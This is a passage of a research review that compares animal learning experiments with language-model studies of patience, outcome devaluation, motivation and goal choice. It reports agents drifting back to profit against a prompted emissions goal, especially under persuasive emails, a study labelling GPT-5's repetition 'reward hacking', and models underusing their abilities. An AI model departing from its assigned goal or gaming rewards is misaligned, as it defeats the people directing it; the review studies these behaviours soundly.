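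But 11.6% of the Gemini agents waited at first and ate later. Their discounting can't explain this unless they were unsure when the wait would end. Randomness in the model's output might explain it, because a 0.75% chance of eating at each later step would produce the same total. However, this randomness would spread the eating evenly over the 20 minutes, and the mean eating time of about three minutes suggests that most of these agents ate early.

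### Sooner-or-later choices

Most research on time preferences in language models uses single choices. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between 1,000 tokens of an imaginary currency in a month and a larger number later, with annual interest rates from 5% to 200%. GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, and the interest rate made no difference. When the second payment came three years after the first, it was no more likely to wait for 27,000 tokens than for 1,157. GPT-3.5 could compare the amounts, since it preferred the larger one when both payments came at the same time.

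GPT-4's choices responded to the interest rate but still strongly favored earlier rewards. When Goli and Singh offered it dollars, its answers implied a discount rate of 119% a year, at which a dollar in a year's time is worth 46 cents today. Comparable studies of people found rates between 4% and 30%. Asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before choosing raised the share of choices for the later reward from 16% to 34.5%, averaged over 22 languages.

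These results are now mainly of historical interest, since later models give quite different answers. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices, which psychologists usually score with a hyperbolic formula:

present value = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay in days)

A higher k means less patience. People in the comparison group had a k of about 0.013, at which $100 in 30 days is worth $72 now. The models had values below 0.005, at which the same $100 would be worth at least $87. In 2023, GPT-4 seemed far less patient than people, while these models seem more patient. The studies used different models and questions, so they don't show a steady trend. Step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect. It made a four-billion-parameter model less patient and an eight-billion-parameter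 one more patient.

A low discount rate also doesn't guarantee that a model's choices make sense. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models were generally more consistent when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, followed expected value closely when it chose between a gamble and a sure payment. The researchers then varied the delay and the premium, which is how much larger the later payment was, and fitted the model's choices to

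chance of choosing later = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium)))

A decision-maker who dislikes waiting has a negative b₁, so a longer delay requires a larger premium to keep the chance of choosing the later reward the same. Qwen3-4B instead needed less compensation for longer delays. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the normal pattern, though it discounted little over short periods. Calling Qwen3-4B "patient" would be misleading, because even a very patient person doesn't prefer to wait longer for the same money.

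### Changing a model's time preference

Since a prompt can make Gemini act like an impatient child, a prompt might also make a model patient. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Each model then read eight choices between small payments at different times and picked the first one where it would prefer to wait. The researchers converted this answer into a discount factor, which could differ by at most 0.33 between the two instructions. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before they answer, came close to that difference.

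Some of the other models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 gave the same answer every time, whereas one of the Llama models gave scattered answers to the same question. Mazyaki and colleagues treat a large shift as a sign that a model can adapt to its user. Such adaptability may be useful in an assistant, but a large shift is evidence that the model understood the instruction, not that it had a time preference of its own.

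Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for such a preference inside a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without extended reasoning. Probes trained on the model's internal activity distinguished short-term from long-term preferences with 99.2% accuracy at layer 26. The researchers also swapped activity between runs with different time horizons to find which parts of the model affected its choice. Several methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, especially one component of layer 24.

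They then added a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activity while it answered. In the strongest case, at layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, which would raise an even chance of choosing the long-term option to 77%. The vector worked well only at layers 19 to 22, below the layer where the probes were most accurate. At higher strengths, the model's writing got worse.

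The vector may have changed how the model valued delayed rewards, or it may only have made long-term language more likely, since it also shifted the model's longer answers from dealing with urgent problems to discussing strategy. The researchers could test this by repeating the 27 choices with the vector in place. If the vector changed how the model valued delayed rewards, the model should accept smaller premiums for waiting but still respond to the size of each reward. If it only favored long-term language, the model might choose the later payment whatever its size.

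Another result suggests that the model made little use of what it represented about time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered it $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years. Only the smaller payment could arrive before the deadline, but the model chose the larger one about half the time. Its choice depended mainly on which option was listed first, and the size of the larger payment hardly mattered. Of the 30 models they tested, only frontier models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Choosing money that will arrive too late is a failure of means-end reasoning and has little to do with patience, because the chosen action can't bring about the result in time.

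### Self-control without a real wait

*Inhibitory control in teleost fish* describes self-control as the capacity to resist a small, immediate reward to get a larger one later. The word "resist" implies that the immediate reward tempts the animal, and animals often behave as if it does. Dogs that lay down, looked away from the food or moved farther from it were more likely to wait for a better reward. Chimpanzees waited longer when they had toys, and they played with the toys more when the food was within reach than when they could see it but not get it. This suggests that they found waiting difficult and used the toys to distract themselves.

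The marshmallow benchmark simulates a 20-minute wait by announcing each minute in turn and having the model reply. The model has no appetite and does no processing between replies, so it has no wait to endure. Unless the prompt supplies a reason to eat, the task is a choice between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2. Gemini's near-perfect score without a persona is therefore not evidence of self-control, because an agent that simply picks the larger number would also wait every time.

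Even the repeated decisions to wait may be less demanding than they look. After ten minutes, the transcript contains a long run of "I wait", and a model that tends to continue patterns will write it again. The same copying that makes a small model repeat a failed command could make an agent look persistent in this test.

Experimenters could test how the stated waiting time affects eating by varying it separately from the number of decisions. One agent would make 20 decisions a minute apart, another 20 decisions a day apart, and a third five decisions spread over 20 minutes. If the agents ate more often when the steps were days, the model would be responding to the stated length of the wait. The stated time would have little effect if eating depended only on the number of decisions.

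A test could also make the agent give something up by waiting, even though it feels no impatience. Suppose an agent has a limited number of steps for two jobs. It can submit a rough result for the first job at any time and earn 1 point, or keep checking on a slow calculation that will eventually earn 2. Each check uses up a step that could have gone to the second job.

A small penalty for waiting would also make it possible to repeat the experiment with the unreliable adult. In the current benchmark, an agent that keeps its marshmallow while it waits loses nothing by waiting, so it should wait even for someone who usually breaks promises. Suppose instead that each of the 20 steps deducts 0.02 points, or 0.4 in total, and that the extra marshmallow is worth 1 point. Waiting then raises the expected score only if the chance of getting the extra marshmallow is above 40%. By Laplace's rule of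 succession, an agent with no other information should put that chance at 75% after two kept promises and 25% after two broken ones, so it should wait in the first case and eat in the second. A model that did so without a persona would be basing its decision on whether waiting was likely to be worthwhile, as the children in the 2013 experiment appeared to do.

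## Outcome devaluation: does an agent stop when its goal loses value?

An experimenter can devalue a food by making a rat ill after the rat eats it, then test whether the rat still presses the lever that used to earn that food. Changing a reward's value for a language-model agent takes one line of code. Experiments on rats and people show why it is harder to interpret the result if the agent keeps pursuing the reward.

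### Does long practice produce habits?

In 1982, Adams varied how long rats trained before their food lost its value. Rats with moderate training then pressed the lever less, but rats with extensive training kept pressing it. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites a long series of later experiments with the same result.

Not all rats follow this pattern. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less if they had just drunk alcohol. By contrast, in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the sliding lever that led Bouton's rats to form habits made rats insensitive to devaluation within a few sessions.

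The effect of long training is harder to find in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009, in an experiment with 31 participants. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five failed attempts to produce it, the last two of which repeated Tricomi's procedure.

| People | Shorter and longer training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|
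| 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | The researchers disconnected the electrodes that gave shocks to one wrist |
| 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | They removed an earpiece that played an unpleasant noise |
| 43 | 32 and 160 trials per symbol | They announced that some coins now cost points |
| 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 key presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| 51 | One day or three days | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |

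Longer training did not reliably make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five experiments. In the first two, people cut their responses to the harmless signal by an average of 74% and 79%, respectively, and hardly changed their responses to the other signal. The effect of training was close to significant in the second experiment, but the group with the most practice did no worse than the group with the least.

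The snack experiments also show how instructions can make the result ambiguous. The researchers told people to press "as often or as little as you like". Under that instruction, someone who keeps pressing for a snack she no longer wants may be acting from habit, but she may also be bored or think the experimenter expects it. In the last experiment, de Wit and colleagues therefore added a test in which they told people to respond only for the snack they preferred.

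*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (Gera, Barak and Schonberg, 2023), a later experiment, did find an effect. People played a phone game in which they could search for gold, worth real money, whenever they liked. Each search had a small cost. On the third day for some people and the tenth for others, the game announced that their warehouse was full, so any more gold would be worthless that day. According to the researchers' statistical model, searches fell by about 88% compared with the day before in the short-training group, and still fell by 77% and 72% in the two long-training groups. A separate score of how much each person adjusted did not differ between short and long training.

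### A devaluation test for machines

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a version of the test for AI agents to study compulsive behavior. In an earlier experiment, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes they had been told were worthless. They may have overly strong habits, or they may poorly understand which response leads to which outcome. According to de Wit and colleagues, the five failed attempts to create habits through practice favor the second explanation.

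In the machine version, an agent learns only from the rewards it earns for its responses to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenter then devalues the outcome, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. In the final test, the agent gets no feedback.

If habit is the problem, only the copy with long training should keep responding after devaluation, and it should still report correctly what each response earns. If weak knowledge of outcomes is the problem, both copies should keep responding, and both should report the outcomes poorly. Schulz and Scheuber would also disable the part of the network that links a cue directly to a response. This should restore sensitivity to devaluation in an agent with a strong habit but not in one with weak knowledge of outcomes.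 They regard this as the most informative comparison but acknowledge that researchers can rarely isolate such parts in current models.

Schulz and Scheuber did not run the experiment, and they list this as a limitation. Their results come from a review of 43 published studies and a new analysis of one of them, a study of anxiety in language models.

This type of training seems feasible. An earlier experiment by Schulz used 16 pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs.

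### Finding out and being told

Silently setting the reward to zero tests something different from telling the agent that the reward is now zero. Suppose an agent uses command K to earn blue tickets, each worth one point. In the silent version, the agent is later given some blue tickets and receives no points for them. If it then stops using K, it has combined what it learned about K with what it learned about the tickets, as the rats did with the lever and the pellets.

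K must be unavailable while the agent learns that the tickets are worthless, just as the lever was for the rats. The training also has to use something like a ticket, because if K earned points directly, the experimenter could not show the agent that the outcome had lost its value without also showing it that K no longer earned a reward. If the experimenter changed the reward without letting the agent find out, even a perfectly goal-directed agent would keep choosing K.

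Telling the agent "blue tickets are now worthless" avoids these problems. The agent still has to remember that K earns blue tickets, but it might treat the sentence as an instruction to stop, or stop because people in its training text do so after hearing such news. De Wit and colleagues suspect that an explicit announcement encourages people to think about what they are doing, which could hide a habit. An agent that stops after the announcement has shown that it can use the information, but it might have carried on without the reminder.

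Experience and instruction can affect people differently even when their behavior looks the same. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which some people received shocks after seeing a face, some watched another person receive them, and some were only told that the face predicted a shock. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it clearly. When it appeared too briefly for them to see consciously, the first two groups still reacted, but the group that had only been told about the shock did not.

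### Agents that keep pursuing an earlier goal

The closest existing evidence on language models comes from *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), which tested what happens when an agent has to drop one goal and take up another. Four models managed a simulated investment fund: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The agent's overall goal, set in the prompt, was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It first had to maximize profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then put its whole budget into low-emission companies and sell its high-emission stocks.

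The profit phase lasted 2 to 64 simulated quarters, and the agent then had ten more to pursue the emissions goal. The software fixed when the fund would reach $5 billion but didn't announce it, so the agent had to look up the total. The researchers made sure every agent finished the profit phase with more than 95% of its portfolio in high-emission stocks.

They measured "goal drift" by comparing each agent with a baseline run in which it had only ever pursued the emissions goal:

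drift through action = share of budget put into low-emission stocks in the baseline − share in the test

If an agent put 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks in the baseline but only 60% in the test, its drift was 0.2. Drift through inaction was the extra share of the portfolio still in high-emission stocks at the end.

Drift increased with the length of the profit phase in all four models, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not drift through action in any of 240 runs and drifted only slightly through inaction in the hardest conditions, even after 64 quarters (about 86,000 tokens). In some runs, emails and news articles arguing for profit appeared during the last ten quarters and increased the drift.

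The pattern resembles Adams's result in that longer pursuit of the first goal made it harder to stop. But for each model, all 20 runs at a given length continued from the same recorded profit phase, so an oddity in that record could have affected all of them. The models are also old, and Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare newer ones because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well on it.

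### Habit, imitation or misunderstanding?

Much of the drift doesn't count as habit, because an agent that merely keeps its old stocks isn't making a response. When there were no emails or articles, Claude 3.5 Haiku had almost no drift through action even after long profit phases, though it increasingly failed to sell. It had stopped buying stocks for profit, so in a devaluation test it would count as having stopped the trained action.

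Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were imitating the earlier part of their transcripts. They tested this and other explanations by changing what the agents could read from the profit phase.

| Change to the record | Effect on drift |
|---|---|
| One repeated token replaced it, at the same length | Mostly much lower, with little increase at greater lengths |
| Random strings replaced the agent's messages and tool calls | Drift increased with length |
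| The software deleted it but kept the portfolio | No significant increase with length |
| Another model's record replaced it | GPT-4o mini drifted less with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record; Sonnet drifted more with GPT-4o mini's |

These results fit imitation better than habit. A rat's habit survives when the experimenter takes the animal out of the box and later puts it back, but the effect of a longer profit phase largely disappeared when the transcript was removed. Sonnet also started to drift after reading a record of another model's investments. It had never practiced those choices, so it could not have formed a habit.

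The evidence for imitation has weaknesses too. An agent that copies random strings can't call its tools, so it gets the maximum drift score without showing any attachment to profit. Most of the correlations between this test and the original drift, and most of the differences when two models swapped records, were not statistically significant. Deleting the transcript also simplified the task, because the agent started with the fund already above $5 billion and never had to notice a change.

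An agent might also keep buying because it failed to notice the change. If it didn't look up the fund's total, or overlooked it, it would still treat making a profit as its job. Its purchases would then be goal-directed, just as a rat that hasn't learned the pellets are bad still has a reason to press.

At the end, the researchers asked each agent to state its goal. Without the emails and articles, agents that misstated it almost always described a mix of profit and low emissions. One GPT-4o agent correctly described the emissions goal, then identified two high-emission stocks it should sell. It evidently knew the goal but had not applied it to the stocks it already held.

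Ambiguous instructions probably explain little of the drift that occurred without emails and articles, because the prompt told the agents to ignore profit completely in the second phase and never to mix the two goals. Ambiguity matters more when the emails arrive, because an investor who writes that pensioners are losing money seems to be asking for a change of policy, and a helpful assistant might agree. In separate runs with a single goal throughout, agents drifted much less under this pressure when the prompt told them to pursue only that goal and ignore the other.

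The agents might also have adopted profit as a goal of their own. Arike and colleagues call this "intrinsification" and designed the experiment partly to look for early signs of it. To help test for it, the experimenter could reverse the growth forecasts at the start of the second phase so that the high-emission stocks became less profitable. An agent that wanted profit would switch to low-emission stocks, while one that was copying its earlier purchases would keep buying the same companies. However, an agent that copied the general pattern of buying whatever grows fastest would also switch, so switching alone would not show that an agent wanted profit.

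### A cleaner experiment

A better test would keep the training out of the transcript. The experimenter could use reinforcement learning to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and then test it in a new conversation, where the agent would have nothing from the training to copy.

In each training trial, the software would offer either command K or command M, and the agent could use it or skip it. K would earn blue tickets and M would earn green ones. Each ticket would be worth one point, and each use of a command would subtract 0.1 points, so the agent would lose points if it kept working for worthless tickets. One copy of the model would train for 50 trials and another for 5,000. The first copy would also train on unrelated tasks until both had completed the same number of training steps, because long training can change a model in ways other than forming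 habits.

The test conversation would begin at an exchange desk, where the agent could hand in tickets but not use K or M. Half the copies would get nothing for tickets of one color, without being told beforehand. The other half would read that this color was now worthless. The devalued color would vary between copies, so a general preference for K or M would cancel out.

The agent would then choose whether to use K or M, and the software would reply only that it had recorded the choice and would give the score later. Each choice would start from the same saved conversation, so the agent could not copy its previous answer. The main measure would be

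sensitivity = use of the command for valuable tickets − use of the command for worthless tickets

For example, a copy that uses the two commands 95% and 5% of the time has a sensitivity of 90 percentage points. If the copy with long training uses them 95% and 60% of the time, its sensitivity is 35 points.

Two checks would run in separate conversations so that the questions couldn't influence the main test. One would ask which ticket each command earns. The other would offer tickets of both colors for a small fee, much as Gera and colleagues let people pay to collect gold after the warehouse was full. If an agent still bought the worthless tickets, it would not have understood the devaluation, and its use of the command that earns them would not show whether it was acting out of habit.

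To test for imitation, researchers would have an untrained copy read the full transcript of the long training before it visited the exchange desk. Schulz and Scheuber call this a "told copy" and recommend first checking on another task that the model can use such a transcript, since a small model might ignore it. The table shows whether each explanation predicts that the agent will stop using the command for worthless tickets.

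| Explanation | Short training | Long training | No training, transcript in view | Knows what each command earns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed action | Stops | Stops | Stops | Yes |
| Habit | Stops | Continues | Stops | Yes |
| Imitation of the transcript | Stops | Stops | Continues | Yes |
| Misunderstood instructions | Continues | Continues | Continues | Yes |
| Poor knowledge of outcomes | Continues | Continues | Stops | No, unless it can read the transcript |

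The habit prediction applies most clearly to the silent version. If the copy with long training carried on after discovering the tickets were worthless but stopped when told, the announcement might have overridden a habit. If it carried on in both versions, the habit would be stronger. If it stopped only in the silent version, that would suggest it had misread or disbelieved the announcement.

An agent could pass the devaluation test without working out the consequences of its actions step by step. Carvalho and colleagues describe a learner that stores a prediction of where each action eventually leads and multiplies it by the current value of that outcome. If K leads to blue tickets 90% of the time, the value of K falls from 0.9 to zero as soon as the tickets become worthless, so this learner would pass. But it would fail if an intermediate step changed, because its stored prediction would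 be out of date.

The experimenter could test for this by having command K open a red box containing a blue ticket, and command M open a yellow box containing a green one. After training, with both commands unavailable, the agent would open the boxes and find that the tickets had been swapped. If blue tickets then lost their value, the agent should avoid M, which now leads to them. An agent that avoided K instead would be relying on its old prediction that K leads to blue tickets.

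## Hunger in animals and instructions in models

A rat that presses a lever for pellets is already hungry when the test begins. It doesn't have to be told to want food, and the experimenter can make it more or less hungry by changing when it last ate. A language model has no equivalent of hunger for the experimenter to use, so the experimenter has to give it a goal in the prompt, usually by telling it to earn as many points as it can.

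### What food does in an experiment

An animal is hungry before the task begins, so the experimenter can check its hunger separately by weighing it or offering it free food. Rats in the radial maze experiment had fallen to 85% of their normal weight before training began, so if one failed to collect the food, lack of interest was an unlikely reason.

Hunger and thirst also vary with deprivation. According to *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule*, rats eat and drink more than their earlier average after a long time without food or water. The two needs affect each other. Rats drink more after a period without water if they had food during it, so an experimenter who wants to control thirst also has to keep track of food.

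A rat that has just eaten its fill of pellets has less reason to press a lever for more, although the lever works as well as before. Satiation devalues an outcome without making the animal ill, and it wears off, so the experimenter can check whether the rat resumes pressing when it is hungry again.

Finally, hunger competes with fear, cold and fatigue. A hungry mouse may avoid crossing a bright, open space to reach food, but a hungrier mouse may cross it. The experimenter can measure the strength of one want by how much of another it overcomes.

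### Hunger as a rival explanation

The same variability makes it hard to compare species. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman faced this problem with reversal learning, in which the reward repeatedly switches from one option to the other. Some animals adapt faster with each switch, but the fish in his comparison did not. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, quote his 1965 warning that the testing conditions might explain the difference. He listed several possible causes, which he called contextual variables, including "degree of hunger," the attractiveness of the reward, and the demands on the animal's senses and movements.

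Experimenters can't make a fish and a rat equally hungry, because a day without food affects each differently. But they can test each species at several levels of hunger and with several sizes of reward. If the fish improve at one of these levels, their earlier failure was probably due to motivation. If the fish fail at every level while the rats succeed at every level, hunger is unlikely to explain the difference, even without matching individual fish and rats for hunger.

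In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence. He argued that researchers should first attribute any apparent difference to contextual variables. *Human Choice Predicted by Obtained Reinforcers, Not by Reinforcement Predictors* explains that he thought researchers had not repeated their experiments systematically enough, with different motivation and stimuli, to rule these variables out. Macphail also recognized that there is "no finite catalogue" of things to vary. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* accepts that his hypothesis may be impossible to disprove, because researchers can never be sure that they have found the right conditions for a species.

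That is a weakness in the hypothesis, but varying the conditions has still corrected some mistakes. Colombo and Scarf describe pigeons that learned to peck whichever shape matched a sample, then failed with new shapes, as if they had no general idea of "same". Later experimenters made pigeons peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared and trained them with three shapes instead of two. These pigeons did about as well with new stimuli as monkeys did. The experimenters varied the procedure rather than hunger, but a researcher who had tested only the original procedure would have underestimated the birds.

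### Ability, misreading or lack of effort

CheeseBench instructs a model to maximize its total reward. A model that scores badly may be unable to solve the maze, may have misread what counts as reward, or may not have used its full ability. An experimenter working with a rat can investigate the last possibility by making the rat hungrier.

Everitt and colleagues looked for a lack of effort in models by turning their definition of goal-directedness, how fully a model uses its abilities, into a score:

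goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score at full ability − random score)

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly different readings each time. If towers of two random blocks average 15 cm, the model measures well enough that it could average 18 cm, and its towers actually average 17 cm, then its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

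The researchers estimated measuring skill in a separate task where the model only had to find the height of one block. Every model took more measurements per block in that task than when measuring was the first step toward building something. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built poorly balanced towers without doing so. Longer transcripts don't fully explain the difference, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

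The gap could still come from poor planning. A model that doesn't realize how much the tower depends on accurate measurements has no reason to repeat them. Everitt and colleagues say that the transcripts nearly always showed the right general approach, which makes poor planning less likely but doesn't rule it out. They also point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly. Such training could compete with the stated goal, much as an animal's need to save energy competes with its hunger.

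### Telling a model to try harder

Everitt and colleagues also tried to change the model's motivation directly. They added a sentence to the prompt, either encouraging the model to "really go for it" or telling it that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". They report the effect for one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the two-block tower. Encouragement improved its performance and discouragement reduced it, especially when there were five blocks to choose from. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below its estimated ability.

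These sentences only loosely resemble a change in hunger. Withholding food makes a rat want pellets more without telling it how to behave, whereas a model could take "why bother" as permission to do less. Encouragement might also lead the model to do more of everything, whether or not it helps.

An experimenter could check this by making the measuring tool exact in some runs and telling the model so. A second measurement would then be useless, and a model pursuing only a taller tower would take just one. If encouragement still led to repeated measuring, the encouragement would be increasing activity rather than pursuit of the goal. A test closer to those with hungry fish could make the tower worth 1, 10 or 100 points, with a small deduction for each measurement. A model pursuing points should measure more as the tower's value rose, until more measuring no longer helped.

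### Points against pain and pleasure

Another way to study motivation is to make two wants conflict. Some animals tolerate more extreme temperatures to get tastier food. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) adapts this conflict to text. The model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, and the prompt told it to maximize points. In one experiment, the prompt added that choosing 3 would bring "a momentary feeling of pain". In the other, choosing 2 would bring a momentary feeling of pleasure.

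The researchers described the strength of the feeling either as a number up to 10 or in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" or "exhilarating". They ran each version 50 times on nine models. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, all nine models chose 3 every time.

The table shows what eight of the models did. "Switches" means that most answers moved from 3 to the alternative once the feeling was strong enough.

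| Model | Pain for choosing 3 | Pleasure for choosing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | Switches on both scales | Switches on both scales |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Switches on both scales | Keeps choosing 3 |
| GPT-4o | Switches on the number scale only | Switches on both scales |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly avoids 3 at every level | Switches on the word scale only |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 | Avoid 3 at every level | Keep choosing 3 |
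| Claude 3 Opus | Avoids 3 at every level, sometimes by refusing to play | Chooses 3 less as pleasure rises; often refuses on the word scale |
| Llama 3.1-405b | Chooses 3 less as the number rises; ignores the words | Chooses 3 less as the number rises; mostly ignores the words |

The ninth model, the small Llama 3.1-8b, often chose 1, which earns fewer points than 2 and has no advantage over it.

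Some of the switches were abrupt. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each extra point of pain multiplied the odds of choosing 3 by 0.06. If it chose 3 in 90% of runs at one level, the fitted curve predicts 35% at the next level and 3% at the one after. For Llama 3.1-405b, the multiplier was 0.42, so 90% would become 79%. Other results suggest that the models did not process the scale as the researchers intended. Command R+ gave up points when the penalty was "extremely intense" pain but went back to choosing 3 when it was "excruciating".

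Keeling and colleagues suspect that training explains why some models never chose the painful option. Developers had trained some of these models to avoid harm, and when Claude 3 Opus refused to play, it objected to encouraging self-harm. Training to be helpful could also explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro put the user's points ahead of pleasure. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not compare these models with versions without that training.

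The experiment was meant as a step toward tests of sentience, and Keeling and colleagues say it can't settle whether models are sentient. It is also limited as evidence about motivation, because avoiding pain always meant giving up one point. If option 3 were worth 30 points instead of 3, a model that weighed pain against points should tolerate more pain before switching, but a model with a fixed rule, such as avoiding any pain above 5, would switch at the same level as before.

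The experiment also needs a control for wording. The prompt introduces the pain with "However" right after the goal, which may suggest that the model should avoid option 3. The experimenter could replace "pain" with an invented word and keep the rest of the sentence. If the model still switched as the number rose, it would be responding to the form of the warning. The game also can't show satiation, because each run is a new conversation with no earlier pleasures.

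### Tracing the choice inside a model

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) used the same game to study the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B-it, a fairly small Google model. The model almost never chose 3 when 3 came with pain, whatever the intensity, and it often chose 2 when 2 came with pleasure.

Probes trained on the model's activity separated the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts perfectly, from the earliest layers onward. A classifier that only counted words did worse, but this is weak evidence that the model represents anything beyond the words. One set of prompts contains "pain" where the other contains "pleasure", so a word count should separate them perfectly too. Bianco and Shiller also scored the probes on the same prompts they used to fit them, and they claim only that the information is present.

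They then tested whether the model used this information. They took the difference between its average activity on pleasure prompts and on pain prompts, and added this pattern to its activity, or subtracted it, while it was choosing. The model gives each possible answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines which answer is likelier:

chance of choosing 2 over 3 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score for 2 − score for 3)))

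Before any change, the difference was 1.25, which gives a 78% chance of choosing 2. At the most sensitive place tested, the strongest push toward pleasure raised that chance to 96%, and the strongest push toward pain lowered it to 28%. But these pushes were very large, and small ones had almost no effect. At one layer, pushing toward pleasure made 2 less likely. Removing the pattern left the choice almost unchanged, so the model probably did not depend on it much.

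The direction of the effect is also hard to interpret because pain always went with option 3 and pleasure with option 2, so both gave the model a reason to choose 2. The pattern that separates the two sets of prompts may partly reflect which number appeared in the warning or promise. An experimenter could test this by swapping the options in half the prompts. Pushing toward pleasure should make the model favor whichever option the feeling was attached to if the pattern represented the value of the feeling. If the model always favored 2, the pattern would have more to do with the number.

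### Letting people and models choose

In these experiments, the prompt still gave the model a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) left more of the choice of goal to the player. It compared 175 people with five models in a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 rounds, the player picked one of six potions, chose two or four ingredients in order, and found out whether the recipe worked. The people received nothing extra for learning recipes. Afterwards, a surprise test covered all six potions.

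| | Chose the same potion as in the last round | Success in the free rounds | Success on the surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 35% | 26% | 17% |

Centaur is a model trained on the results of psychology experiments. A player who knows one recipe out of six would score about 17% on the test. GPT-5 scored only slightly higher, because it usually found one recipe and then kept brewing the same potion.

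Molinaro and colleagues call this "reward hacking", meaning the model exploits a known solution to keep getting positive feedback. That seems harsh, because the prompt didn't include an instruction to learn every recipe. If the point of the game is to fill flasks, repeating a recipe that works is sensible. The people may have moved on because a known recipe had become boring or had nothing more to teach them. This resembles satiation, since success with one potion made brewing it again less appealing. GPT-5's choices show no sign of this effect.

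Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices are harder to explain as attempts to succeed. In all 50 runs, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list, and it kept choosing that potion even though it succeeded about as often as random guessing would. With acrobatic moves in place of potions, its success rate rose to 45%, but it still repeated its previous choice 96% of the time.

A second task gave players an overall goal and let them choose how to pursue it. They had to fill as many fishing nets as possible, each with a single kind of animal (crab, octopus or fish). In every round they accepted one of three offers, and switching animals emptied the net. The offers sometimes shifted enough to make switching worthwhile. People tended to stay with their first choice too long, and GPT-5 stayed even longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, once in each.

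A rat that works this persistently for one food might be very hungry for it. Claude's persistence could also come from copying, since the prompt listed all its earlier choices. Its preference for the first item on a list can't be the cause, because the researchers shuffled the offers in every round. In the potion game, cutting the visible history to as few as 12 rounds hardly changed which goals the models chose, but 12 identical choices are still enough for a model to copy.

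The experimenter could give Claude a saved game in which another player had been collecting octopus, then let the offers shift in favor of crab. Half the runs would include a list of the earlier choices, and the other half would show only the current contents of the net. If Claude stayed with octopus only when it could see the list, it would probably be copying the earlier choices. If it stayed with octopus in both cases, it would be putting too much weight on what was already in the net, as people do.

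### Can an instruction stand in for hunger?

Much of people's goal-directed behavior begins with someone else's request. In the experiments on human habits, participants worked for coins and points that had value only because the experimenter said so. Heyes and Dickinson's criteria do not require a desire to come from the body. By this reasoning, an instruction such as "maximize your points" is as good a source of a goal as hunger.

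The objection is that hunger can be observed outside the task, but a goal given by instruction may not be. A rat's weight and appetite show that it wants food before it touches the lever. If the only sign that a model wants points is that it follows the prompt, the experiment may be measuring obedience. The marshmallow benchmark has the same problem, since an agent ate the treat after reading that it craved sweets.

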